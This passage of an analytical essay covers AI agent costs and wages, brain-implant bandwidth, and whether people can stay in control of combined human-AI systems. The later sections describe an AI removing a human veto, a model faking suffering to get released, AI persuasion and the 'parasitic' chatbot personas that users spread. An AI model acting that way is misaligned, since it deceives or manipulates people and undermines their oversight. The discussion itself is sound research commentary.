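Agents also run out of useful ideas, which an hourly rate doesn't reflect. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, looked for the budget at which people become better value than agents. It tested six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

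Two of the older models found no improvements that held up when retested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent faster. Above a budget of about $3,000, people gave better value than even the best agent, and the volunteers' total effort was worth about $250,000. Running the same agent again does not double the gain, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find. METR's estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and its tests did not include the models released that summer, such as Claude Opus 5.

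For now, agents are often cheaper than people for small jobs, and people may be cheaper for the remaining improvements. That could change quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to an earlier argument by Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, even while the newest systems remain expensive.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, expect the change to be slower. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A single business often does too little of a task to justify building a system for it. General-purpose models that can process any picture have weakened this argument, because each task no longer needs its own system.

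### When the ceiling drops below the cost of food

An agent that costs $66 an hour caps pay for the same work at $528 for an eight-hour day. At $1 an hour, the cap is $8. That is still above the World Bank's line of $3 a day, but the cap would fall below it if the agent cost 37 cents an hour. Ord's cheapest agents already cost 40 cents an hour in 2025, though allowing for the half of tasks they failed would double that. The $3 line marks subsistence for the very poorest, and a person in Chicago would be unable to pay her rent even on $8 a day.

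Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher with AGI than before any automation. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people used to, they would earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them can't increase total output, so they must have been producing at least that much where they were, and competition would have ensured that they were paid for it. On this reasoning, workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before automation, though some could lose badly while others gained.

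Thompson and colleagues think the benefit to workers is much less certain, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, while real workers start from one that is already partly automated. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to avoid paying workers the value of what they produce.

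The zone without AI also needs land and energy, which Restrepo acknowledges is a gap in the argument. Suppose 100 people farm land that yields 150 daily rations and pay 30 rations in rent, which leaves them 1.2 each. If a company that wants the land for solar panels offers the landlord the equivalent of 80 rations, the farmers have to match the offer or leave. Matching it leaves them 0.7 rations each, though they work as hard and grow as much as before.

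If the farmers own the land, the same offer can't hurt them. They pay no rent, so they have 1.5 rations each and can turn the offer down. An offer of more than 150 rations would make them richer, and they could stop farming. Restrepo makes a similar point about the whole economy. Even where land is scarce, wages and rents together rise, provided the owners of AI pay for what they use instead of seizing it. But the rent goes to landowners, and most people who live on $3 a day own very little land.

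## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

A brain can contribute to a computing system only what it can exchange with the rest of the system. Elon Musk thinks this exchange limits people. He says thumbs and voices are too slow, so engineers should connect the machine directly to the brain. His argument assumes that people have far more to tell a machine than their bodies can express. If they don't, even a perfect implant would transmit little more than speech and typing already do.

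### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely options provides log₂ N bits, so a person who picks one plan out of 1,024 supplies 10 bits.

An alphabet of 26 letters would seem to give 4.7 bits per keystroke. But English is so predictable that most letters add much less, and anyone who has read "eleph" can guess the rest. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put the average at about one bit per letter. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, apply his figure to an expert who types 120 words a minute:

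2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second, so Musk is right that typing holds many people back. But speaking at 160 words a minute gives about 13 bits per second, and people can already dictate to their phones.

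Zheng and Meister argue that people would gain little even if they could bypass the body. Their best evidence comes from competitors who memorize a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and Tommy Cherry memorized one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He then spent slightly longer turning the cube. If his hands were the bottleneck, he should have memorized the arrangement much faster than he solved it.

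Other feats give similar rates:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object at a glance | 30–50 |

The usual figure of ten bits per second is a round number for a range from about 5 to 50. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) describes a separate laboratory experiment, which estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to, at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

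The senses take in far more information than people act on. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister calculate that people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and nobody knows why billions of neurons together produce so little.

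People don't feel this slow, and Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a rich inner life waiting to get out "the Musk illusion". Because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, she feels as if she could have them all, but she has them one at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through his implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get past this limit.

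### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, objects that Zheng and Meister ignore the signals that keep people upright or help them catch themselves when they trip. Counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times, and in 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Musk wants to exchange ideas with an AI, so his case depends on the conscious tasks.

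In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates how much information it takes to describe a person's changing posture. He considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second, which comes to about 465 bits per second. But his calculation treats every position as equally likely at each update. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, so the true figure must be much lower.

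Estimates for speech also depend on what researchers count. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when they count its sounds and about 13 when they count its words. The figure of ten bits per second is therefore not a fixed constant, but even a rate of 50 would leave Musk well short of the enormous gain he hopes for.

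A more serious gap is that all these measurements depend on what people eventually do. People might form plans or ideas much faster than they can report them, even after memorising a cube. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts this as an open empirical question but gives a reason to doubt it. Brains evolved to control bodies, so intentions thousands of times faster than the body would have had nothing to control. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have nearly the same timing, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all of them.

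An implant might also pick up signals a person didn't choose to send, such as fatigue, a shift of attention, or the brain's response to a mistake. An AI that detected a person's doubt before she put it into words could save her time. But Jiang points out that a word can become active in the brain because someone is reading it, imagining it or deliberately not saying it. The person therefore has to confirm a signal before the machine treats it as her opinion, and she can do that only at the speed of conscious thought.

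A slow link can still be useful if the machine already has a lot of relevant information. Jiang notes that people who share a history can convey a great deal in a few words. An AI that has worked out 1,024 sensible plans needs only 10 bits to identify the one its user prefers. Better software is therefore a plausible alternative to a faster link, although the user would need much longer than a second to choose well among 1,024 plans.

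### From a firing neuron to a word

Most current implants read movement rather than thought. A paralysed person moves a cursor in four steps:

1. She tries to move her hand. Neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire, although the signal never reaches her muscles.
2. Electrodes beside the neurons detect small changes in voltage. A chip amplifies them and counts the spikes on each electrode many times a second.
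3. Software called a decoder converts the counts into a direction and speed. It learns how to do this while she watches a cursor travel to a target and tries to move along with it.
4. The cursor moves on the screen, and she corrects it as she would correct her hand.

Suppose one neuron fires more when a user tries to move a cursor right, and another when she tries to move it left. If they fire R and L times a second, a very simple decoder might set the cursor's rightward speed at 0.2 × (R − L) centimetres per second. When R is 35 and L is 10, the cursor moves right at 5 centimetres per second. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and its decoder has to combine many noisy channels in this way.

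For speech, the person tries to say a sentence while the decoder estimates which sound she is attempting at each moment. A language model then turns the sounds into likely words. If the signals fit "pear" and "bear" equally well, the model selects "pear" after "I ate a". Part of the sentence therefore comes from the model's training on English, and a wrong guess can still read fluently.

Errors reduce the rate at which an implant transmits information. If a person chooses among N equally likely targets, hits the right one with probability P and takes T seconds per choice, the standard formula for the rate is

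B = (1/T) × [log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))]

A user who picks one of 32 targets every second without error transmits 5 bits per second. At 90 per cent accuracy the rate drops to about 4. Devices that read the brain from outside the head can be much slower. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system in which the user picks one of ten targets every four seconds, for a maximum of 0.83 bits per second.

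### What the implants can do

About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. It claimed more than 30 later in the year, when it announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind a company needs before it can seek approval to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that regulators have approved the trial, not the implant.

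Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. One passed 10 in his first week. These are Neuralink's own figures. They come from hitting equally likely targets, so they are not directly comparable with rates for English text. Participants who assigned letters to imagined finger movements typed up to 40 words a minute, which is only 3.3 bits per second at one bit per letter.

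Converting everything to that measure, and ignoring errors, gives a fairer comparison of ways to produce text:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted speech in conversation (2024) | 32 | 2.7 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink's best) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
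| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking aloud | 160 | 13 |

The fastest implant in the table got about a quarter of the words wrong. The slower speech result, which Nicholas Card and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, is more impressive. A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used 256 electrodes to choose from 125,000 words, and the system got 97.5 per cent of his words right. Its speed of 32 words a minute is a great improvement for someone whose family can barely understand him, but a healthy person who used the device instead of her voice would lose four-fifths of her speed.

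Synchron threads a mesh tube carrying electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. This avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. The company reported in 2024 that none of the six patients in its American trial had died or suffered lasting disability because of the device during the first year. In March 2025, surgeons in Shanghai implanted a device from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in a man who had lost all four limbs. Within weeks, he was playing chess and racing games on a computer.

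Paradromics received permission in November 2025 for a small trial of speech restoration. It had already reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep, far above any human result. To measure this, the company played tones to the sheep and used recordings from their auditory cortex to work out which tones they had heard. The sheep were not trying to communicate, so the rate measures only how much information the electrodes can pick up. Angle explains why such electrodes are still useful by comparing them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate holds only a few characters.

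### Bostrom's four doubts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. He gave four main reasons: surgery is dangerous, the senses already bring information into the brain very well, the brain's own processing would remain slow, and no two brains store ideas in the same format. He thought healthy people could get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body.

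Surgery now looks somewhat safer than he feared, at least in small trials. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by its device. Some of the threads in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back from his brain, but the company changed its procedure and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. But thirty people are too few to reveal a rare complication, and a paralysed patient can reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone who only wants to type faster.

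It remains very hard to get information into the brain faster than the senses do. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Zheng and Meister put its capacity at up to 100 million bits per second. It also leads to a large area of cortex that specialises in interpreting its signals. An AI can already put more text on a screen than anyone can read, and sending that text straight into the brain would not help a reader whose speed is limited by how fast she can understand it.

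Neuralink has produced some evidence against the doubt about formats. In October 2026 it described moving a decoder from one participant to another while leaving 99 per cent of its settings unchanged. The transferred decoder worked better than the recipient's existing one, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Evidently two brains can represent hand movements in similar ways. They probably represent ideas less similarly, since people have similar hands but learn about mortgages or quantum mechanics in very different ways.

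Bostrom's doubts apply most strongly to sending information into the brain, which Musk's plan also requires. In 2021 researchers connected touch sensors on a robotic arm to electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man, and the sensations roughly halved the time he took to grasp and move objects. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that all patients with eye implants had remained legally blind. But in a trial of a newer chip, published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with it could read substantially more of an eye chart. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page still lists the trial of its own vision implant, which would stimulate the brain directly, as "upcoming".

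Each of these devices restores a sense by supplying the kind of signal that a healthy body would, and none of them transmits an idea. Jiang doubts that an implant could transfer even a physical skill. A pianist's brain activity, copied into a beginner, would suit the pianist's fingers, muscles and sense of timing, so the beginner would still have to practise with her own. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain.

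### Listening with ultrasound

Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes altogether. Active neurons draw more blood, and ultrasound reflected from moving red blood cells can show where the flow has changed. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the level of detail at about a tenth of a millimetre. But blood flow responds one to two seconds after the neurons do, so a cursor steered this way would lag behind the user's intentions.

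The delay does not by itself limit the device to a low rate. If it could reliably tell a million mental states apart, each reading would carry about 20 bits, because a million is about 2²⁰. One reading every two seconds would then transmit about 10 bits per second. No ultrasound device has come close to that in people. Forest Neurotech, the non-profit from which Merge Labs emerged, has tested its ultrasound on patients with brain injuries and detected activity related to hearing, according to Infobae. That result is promising for a scanner but far short of what conversation would require.

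Bone is another obstacle because it distorts sound. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes a plan to put sensors under the skull or behind a window cut in it, so the first devices would still require surgery. Another company, Aleph, says in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that it has made a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living human brain through an intact skull. The image does not decode what the person was thinking.

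The molecular part of Merge Labs' plan is meant to solve the problem of delay. Mikhail Shapiro, one of its scientists, is known for work on gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that some microbes use to float and that reflect ultrasound. If neurons made proteins that reflected ultrasound differently when the cells fired, a device could track the firing directly instead of waiting for blood flow to change. Forest's tests on patients do not show that this approach can work.

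Ultrasound can also change brain activity, and its results in people are more striking. Avvenire describes an experiment in which a single 20-minute session reduced drug cravings in people addicted to opioids for up to 90 days. Gestala, a Chinese company, is starting with chronic pain, and Knutsson, in *China’s ultrasound brain tech race heats up*, reports that some patients in early studies had less pain for up to a week. Reducing a craving takes almost no information, perhaps one bit per session. Bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to how much a device can influence someone, so it matters who controls write access even when the link is slow.

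### A test for the merger case

Nearly all of these results involve patients who regained part of an ability they had lost. They cannot show that an implant would help a healthy person keep up with AI, because a healthy person already has fast hands, a voice and good eyes. Musk's argument would gain support if healthy users solved difficult problems better with an AI connected to their brains than with the same AI used through a screen and microphone.

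A fair experiment would give both groups the same model and the same hours of practice, and use problems that need thought, such as finding the flaw in a proof or planning a factory. It would also test the AI alone, to check whether the person was adding something. A faster cursor would not be enough, since moving a pointer takes up little of the time a person spends on a hard problem.

Present evidence does not justify operating on healthy people for such an experiment, but researchers could run a limited version now. Some people with spinal injuries, including Arbaugh, can speak normally and already have implants. They could work on the same kinds of problem with an AI by voice, by implant and with both together. Current implants mostly read attempted movements and send nothing back, so a poor result would not rule out better devices. But if using the implant with voice worked no better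 than voice alone, that would be a reason to expect more from improving the AI's conversation than from adding electrodes.

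## Who directs a combined human-machine system

A merger between a person and an AI helps people only if human aims steer what the two do together, however fast the link between them becomes. niplav lists three things a person could contribute: values, by rating possible outcomes; cognition, by doing some of the thinking, such as the long-term planning; and policy, by overriding what the machine is about to do. A person could make any of these contributions through a keyboard, and could fail to make them even with an implant.

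### Ratings, plans and vetoes

The person supplies values by signaling how much she would like each outcome that the AI proposes. The AI then searches for the actions most likely to produce the outcomes she rated highest. This works only if her ratings express what she ultimately wants, and niplav doubts that the brain keeps such final values separate from habits and from things it wants only as a means to something else. For example, someone may want a promotion only because she wants money or respect. An AI that treated the promotion as her final goal could get her promoted into a job she hated.

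When a person makes the final decision, whoever selects the options she sees also has power over the result. Suppose an AI could carry out any of 100 plans, which she would rank from best to worst if she saw them all. The AI shows her the five that score highest on its own measure. If that measure is unrelated to her preferences, the best of the five will be about her 17th choice on average. If it is the exact reverse of her preferences, the best will be her 96th choice. She makes the final decision in both cases, and an implant that let her choose among the five in a millisecond would not get her a better plan.

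A person who supplies cognition would replace the part of the AI most likely to cause trouble. In niplav's example, people with implants would do the long-term planning, deciding what should happen over the next year, and the AI would handle only short tasks. An AI that never plans far ahead would find it hard to work towards a distant goal of its own. But engineers would have to separate planning from the rest of the system, and the tasks would have to be short enough to need little planning themselves, since a step like "build the factory" would leave most of the planning to the machine.

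A veto takes less of a person's time. MIT's *brain controlled robots* describes a system that reads a person's EEG to detect when she notices a robot making a mistake, so that the robot can correct itself. She doesn't have to press anything, but she must notice the mistake, which is easier when a robot arm reaches for the wrong box than when a 90-page contract contains a bad clause. The machine must also not interfere with her veto, but a goal-seeking AI has an incentive to remove a partner who can block it, so a veto is most reliable with a machine that would rarely need one.

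### Better data about what people want

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long suggested a more modest use for brain-computer interfaces, improving the data that AI systems use to learn human values. This would require only reading from the brain. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up gives one bit of information. A recording of her brain activity might show how funny, disgusting and exciting she found the answer, all at once. Such recordings might also help developers train a model to think about a sentence roughly as a person does, instead of producing the same words.

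It is hard to know what the signals mean. To learn which brain pattern indicates amusement, researchers have to show people jokes and ask whether they were amused, so the brain data share some of the faults of self-report. Long conceded that a brain signal might not be much better than a rating from 1 to 10, and that heart rate, pupil size and facial expressions could also add information.

In 2025 researchers tried a small version of this, decoding preferences from people's EEG as they read and using them to train a language model to write more positive text. The model did about as well as one trained on ordinary human ratings. This shows the method can work for something as simple as positive sentiment, which people can report well without EEG. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* includes the far more ambitious idea of inferring "value spaces" from an extremely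 large collection of brain recordings. The Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, which summarises another 2023 workshop, lists limited access to human data and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems.

Even with good data about people's values, developers would still have to make an AI act on those values. In a reply in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment*, niplav objects that an AI is unlikely to have trouble understanding what people value. The harder task is making it possible to aim an AI at any goal at all.

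### Loom

The strongest design for keeping a person in charge uses an AI with no aims of its own. *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposed that AI safety researchers work with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or complete tasks. A base model will continue a document in almost any direction. It wanders off the subject, contradicts itself and doesn't work toward an ending. Companies treat these traits as faults, but Kees and janus wanted to keep them and have a human supply the missing sense of purpose, so that "the human is the only one steering".

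Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The user asks for several continuations of a paragraph, cuts the poor ones, and grows new branches from any point. If she picks one of four continuations fifty times, she supplies 100 bits of direction, at two bits per choice, whereas someone who accepts or rejects a finished essay supplies at most one. The model still writes the options, but it has not selected them to promote a plan of its own.

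The method takes a lot of practice, and janus describes spending hours a day with GPT-3. Kees and janus admit that much of the evidence for its usefulness is anecdotal. They also warn that it will always be tempting to automate the human's choices, which could undo the method. The choices people make in a tool like Loom are exactly the data a developer would want for this. Similarly, a designer can make a missile somewhat more accurate by improving its shape, but wind limits how well anyone can aim it in advance, so at some point it is more useful to let the missile steer itself.

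AI developers have since taken that step by training models to plan and carry out tasks as agents. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write nearly all the code changes, and people approved many of them without comment. A programmer who works this way gives direction at the start of a task and perhaps again at the end. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page is still a stub, and most of the posts it lists are two or three years old. That is weak evidence that the use of such tools has declined, since people may use them without writing about them.

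Now that agents are available, people paid to produce software will find it hard to justify using Loom. An hour with Loom might produce a few pages that the user has shaped sentence by sentence, while an hour spent instructing agents can produce a working program. This difference doesn't show that Loom's design was unsafe or that it failed to keep people in control.

### Why a faster channel is not enough

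Supporters of implants could answer that a faster link would let people closely direct fast machines too. niplav replies that merging is "just faster interaction". Anything a supervisor could do through an implant, such as rating an answer or inspecting a model's reasoning, she could do more slowly at a keyboard. If nobody knows which instructions would make an AI safe, sending them faster won't help much.

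A fixed gain in speed also wears off. If an implant makes a supervisor *f* times faster and the AI's speed doubles every *d* months, the AI cancels her gain after *d* × log₂ *f* months. If the AI's speed doubles every year, a twofold gain lasts one year and an eightfold gain lasts three. If enhancement also speeds up AI research, as Bostrom expected, the gain would wear off sooner.

This objection is weaker when a supervisor doesn't have to keep pace. An auditor can check a large company's accounts by sampling, because a few randomly chosen invoices are often enough to reveal widespread errors. Even a year's delay could be valuable if people used it to find a lasting solution. But sampling works badly against a bookkeeper who knows how to make a false invoice look real, and a misaligned AI might be able to do the same.

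Write access makes matters worse by letting such an AI act directly on the brain of the person who is supposed to direct it. People have a lifetime of practice with liars and flatterers and can sometimes tell when someone is manipulating them. niplav points out that the brain has no comparable preparation for hostile signals delivered straight to its neurons. Limiting the device to a few bits might not be enough protection, since one session of ultrasound can apparently reduce a craving for a long time.

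A read-only device closes that route, but the AI would still learn about her psychology, and she would still look at what it showed her. niplav imagines a researcher who uses software to turn a model's inner workings into pictures. A capable enough model might arrange those workings so that the pictures suggested it was suffering from its confinement, to persuade the researcher to release it.

In his dialogue with mishka, Helm-Burger rejects the idea that "some non-zero human element" would make a merged system safe, even if the person seemed trustworthy beforehand. As with AI alone, he would confine a closely connected human-AI team, keep it from gathering resources or building new AI systems, and have people without AI enhancement verify its findings. On this view, the person inside the system cannot be the only one who directs it. mishka wonders what full verification would require, and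 Helm-Burger settles for a degree of confidence that matches the risk.

### "I don't know"

No experiment has tested a full merger, but several show who influences whom when people and AI only exchange text. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI that the researchers had set up to give wrong advice almost every time.

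| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice appears unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

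In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, being able to consult the AI lowered people's accuracy from 28 to 10 per cent and raised their average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying ten cents for a right answer and charging ten cents for a wrong one made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their accuracy to 17 per cent. This was still about half that of people who faced the same stakes without AI.

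The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect. It is usually sensible to trust an adviser who is usually right, and three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked were often right about these films, except on the hardest question. Little was at stake in the question about the uniform, either. But the participants mostly stopped treating "I don't know" as an option, which should worry anyone who relies on a human veto, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to use it.

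AI can also shift people's judgement after they stop asking it for answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) trained an AI on the judgements of people who were slightly biased towards seeing groups of faces as sad. The AI exaggerated the bias, and new participants who worked with it became more biased themselves. If someone influenced in this way supplied the values for a merged system, they would be feeding some of the machine's own output back into it.

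### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that were trying to change people's minds, whereas the AI in the film experiments only gave an answer. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

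The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. The gap was still 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters had returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. In a separate experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

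The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

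This casts some doubt on the hope that a wider link would give people more control. A wider link carries more in both directions, and in these conversations the side that could send more had more influence. Human reading speed must limit this influence at some point, but Musk's "tertiary layer" is meant to remove such limits.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A merged AI could keep talking indefinitely, so this decline is less reassuring for merger than for an election campaign. The researchers also told the AI which side to argue, so the experiments show how well an AI can steer people on someone's behalf, but not what it would steer them towards by itself.

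### Feeling in control

People with brain implants can describe what a closer link with a machine is like. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them when a seizure was likely. One woman came to regard the device as part of herself and felt far more in control of her life, while another patient found the warnings distressing and felt less in control.

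Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send regular pulses into the brain, has also produced both reactions. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients. Most could move much better after treatment, but 19 said they no longer felt like themselves. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt stimulation had let them be more themselves.

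These are small groups of ill people, and none of their devices had a goal of its own. The interviews are still useful because they show the difference between feeling in control and being in control. The woman who had come to see the epilepsy implant as part of herself had to have it removed when the company behind it ran out of money. If an AI's suggestions felt like her own ideas, as Musk hopes, she might wrongly believe she was fully in control.

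### Seeds and spores

Some chatbot users in 2025 seem to have lost much of their control over what they did online, even without an implant. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, and possibly thousands. She describes a pattern that became common in April 2025, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user would report that the chatbot had "awakened" as a named character, then post its manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness until nearly everything on the account was AI-written.

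Many users also helped these characters spread. They published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that could restore a particular character. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model and found that about half worked. If she is right, the users had become human components who supplied the accounts, did the copying and pasting, and kept going after moderators deleted their posts.

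This needn't mean that any AI planned it, because characters that users share will become more common than those they keep private. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely emerged in some such way.

Her evidence has serious limits. She searched by hand for public posts that fitted the pattern, so she could not estimate how common it was among ChatGPT's users. She also found few full transcripts. Her view that most cases were harmful rests on her own reading of them, and she describes some as benign. She says activity fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o.

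One commenter disputes the word "parasitic", arguing that people who believe they have met a conscious being in distress would naturally post on its behalf. The commenter says calling them hosts is like explaining Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez answers that a person can act from kindness and still serve something that harms her. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts, which is the right question because a description that fits every outcome explains very little. But even on the commenter's account, users got their beliefs about the chatbot largely from the chatbot.

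### Designing for shared control

People already share control with institutions and tools. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and most savers don't know which shares their pension fund bought last week. They keep some control because they can get a second opinion, move their money, or sue. Gutoreva and colleagues want people and AI to check each other, which would also let people keep some control. They argue that the partners need not be equals, since experts and novices often coordinate well.

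Some of their more ordinary proposals are that an AI system should show where its claims come from, indicate when it is uncertain, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt people to check when the stakes are high. To find out who is directing the combined system, researchers could measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. People need to depart from those suggestions on the right occasions as well as often enough. If an AI is more accurate than a user on 50 questions out of 100, and she follows it on 50 chosen at random, she relies on it as often as she should, but in about half of those cases she should have trusted her own judgment.

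Gutoreva and colleagues say that nobody has directly validated their framework, and parts of it look optimistic. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people an AI's confidence or its reasons made no significant difference on average. Changing when people see the AI's advice may work better than giving them more information. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people stop and think, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave such protections out.

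## Whether being needed protects people

If a machine can't run without people, they are better placed to demand such protections, but only when they can refuse to work. An AI that depends on power-station engineers can't keep running if it kills them all, and they could stop work if it treated them badly. Cotton planters in the American South also depended on the people who picked their cotton, but used whips and armed patrols to force them to work. When people can't refuse, being needed only gives others a reason to keep them alive and working.

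### The power to stop work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base their account of human influence on this power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, boycott and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because economies and governments depend on human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so a firm that wants customers has to make things that workers want.

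Governments need people to pay taxes and carry out orders. A general who tells his troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that some of them may have relatives in it. Even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Robot soldiers would remove that check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, imagines a late stage of AI development in which every country relies entirely on an automated military. By then generals would no longer have to worry about human soldiers mutinying, though the machines might.

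On this account, people could lose their influence without any AI attacking them. Firms would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would then collect more of their tax from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. They doubt that state payments to everyone would restore people's influence. The payments might keep people fed, but would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

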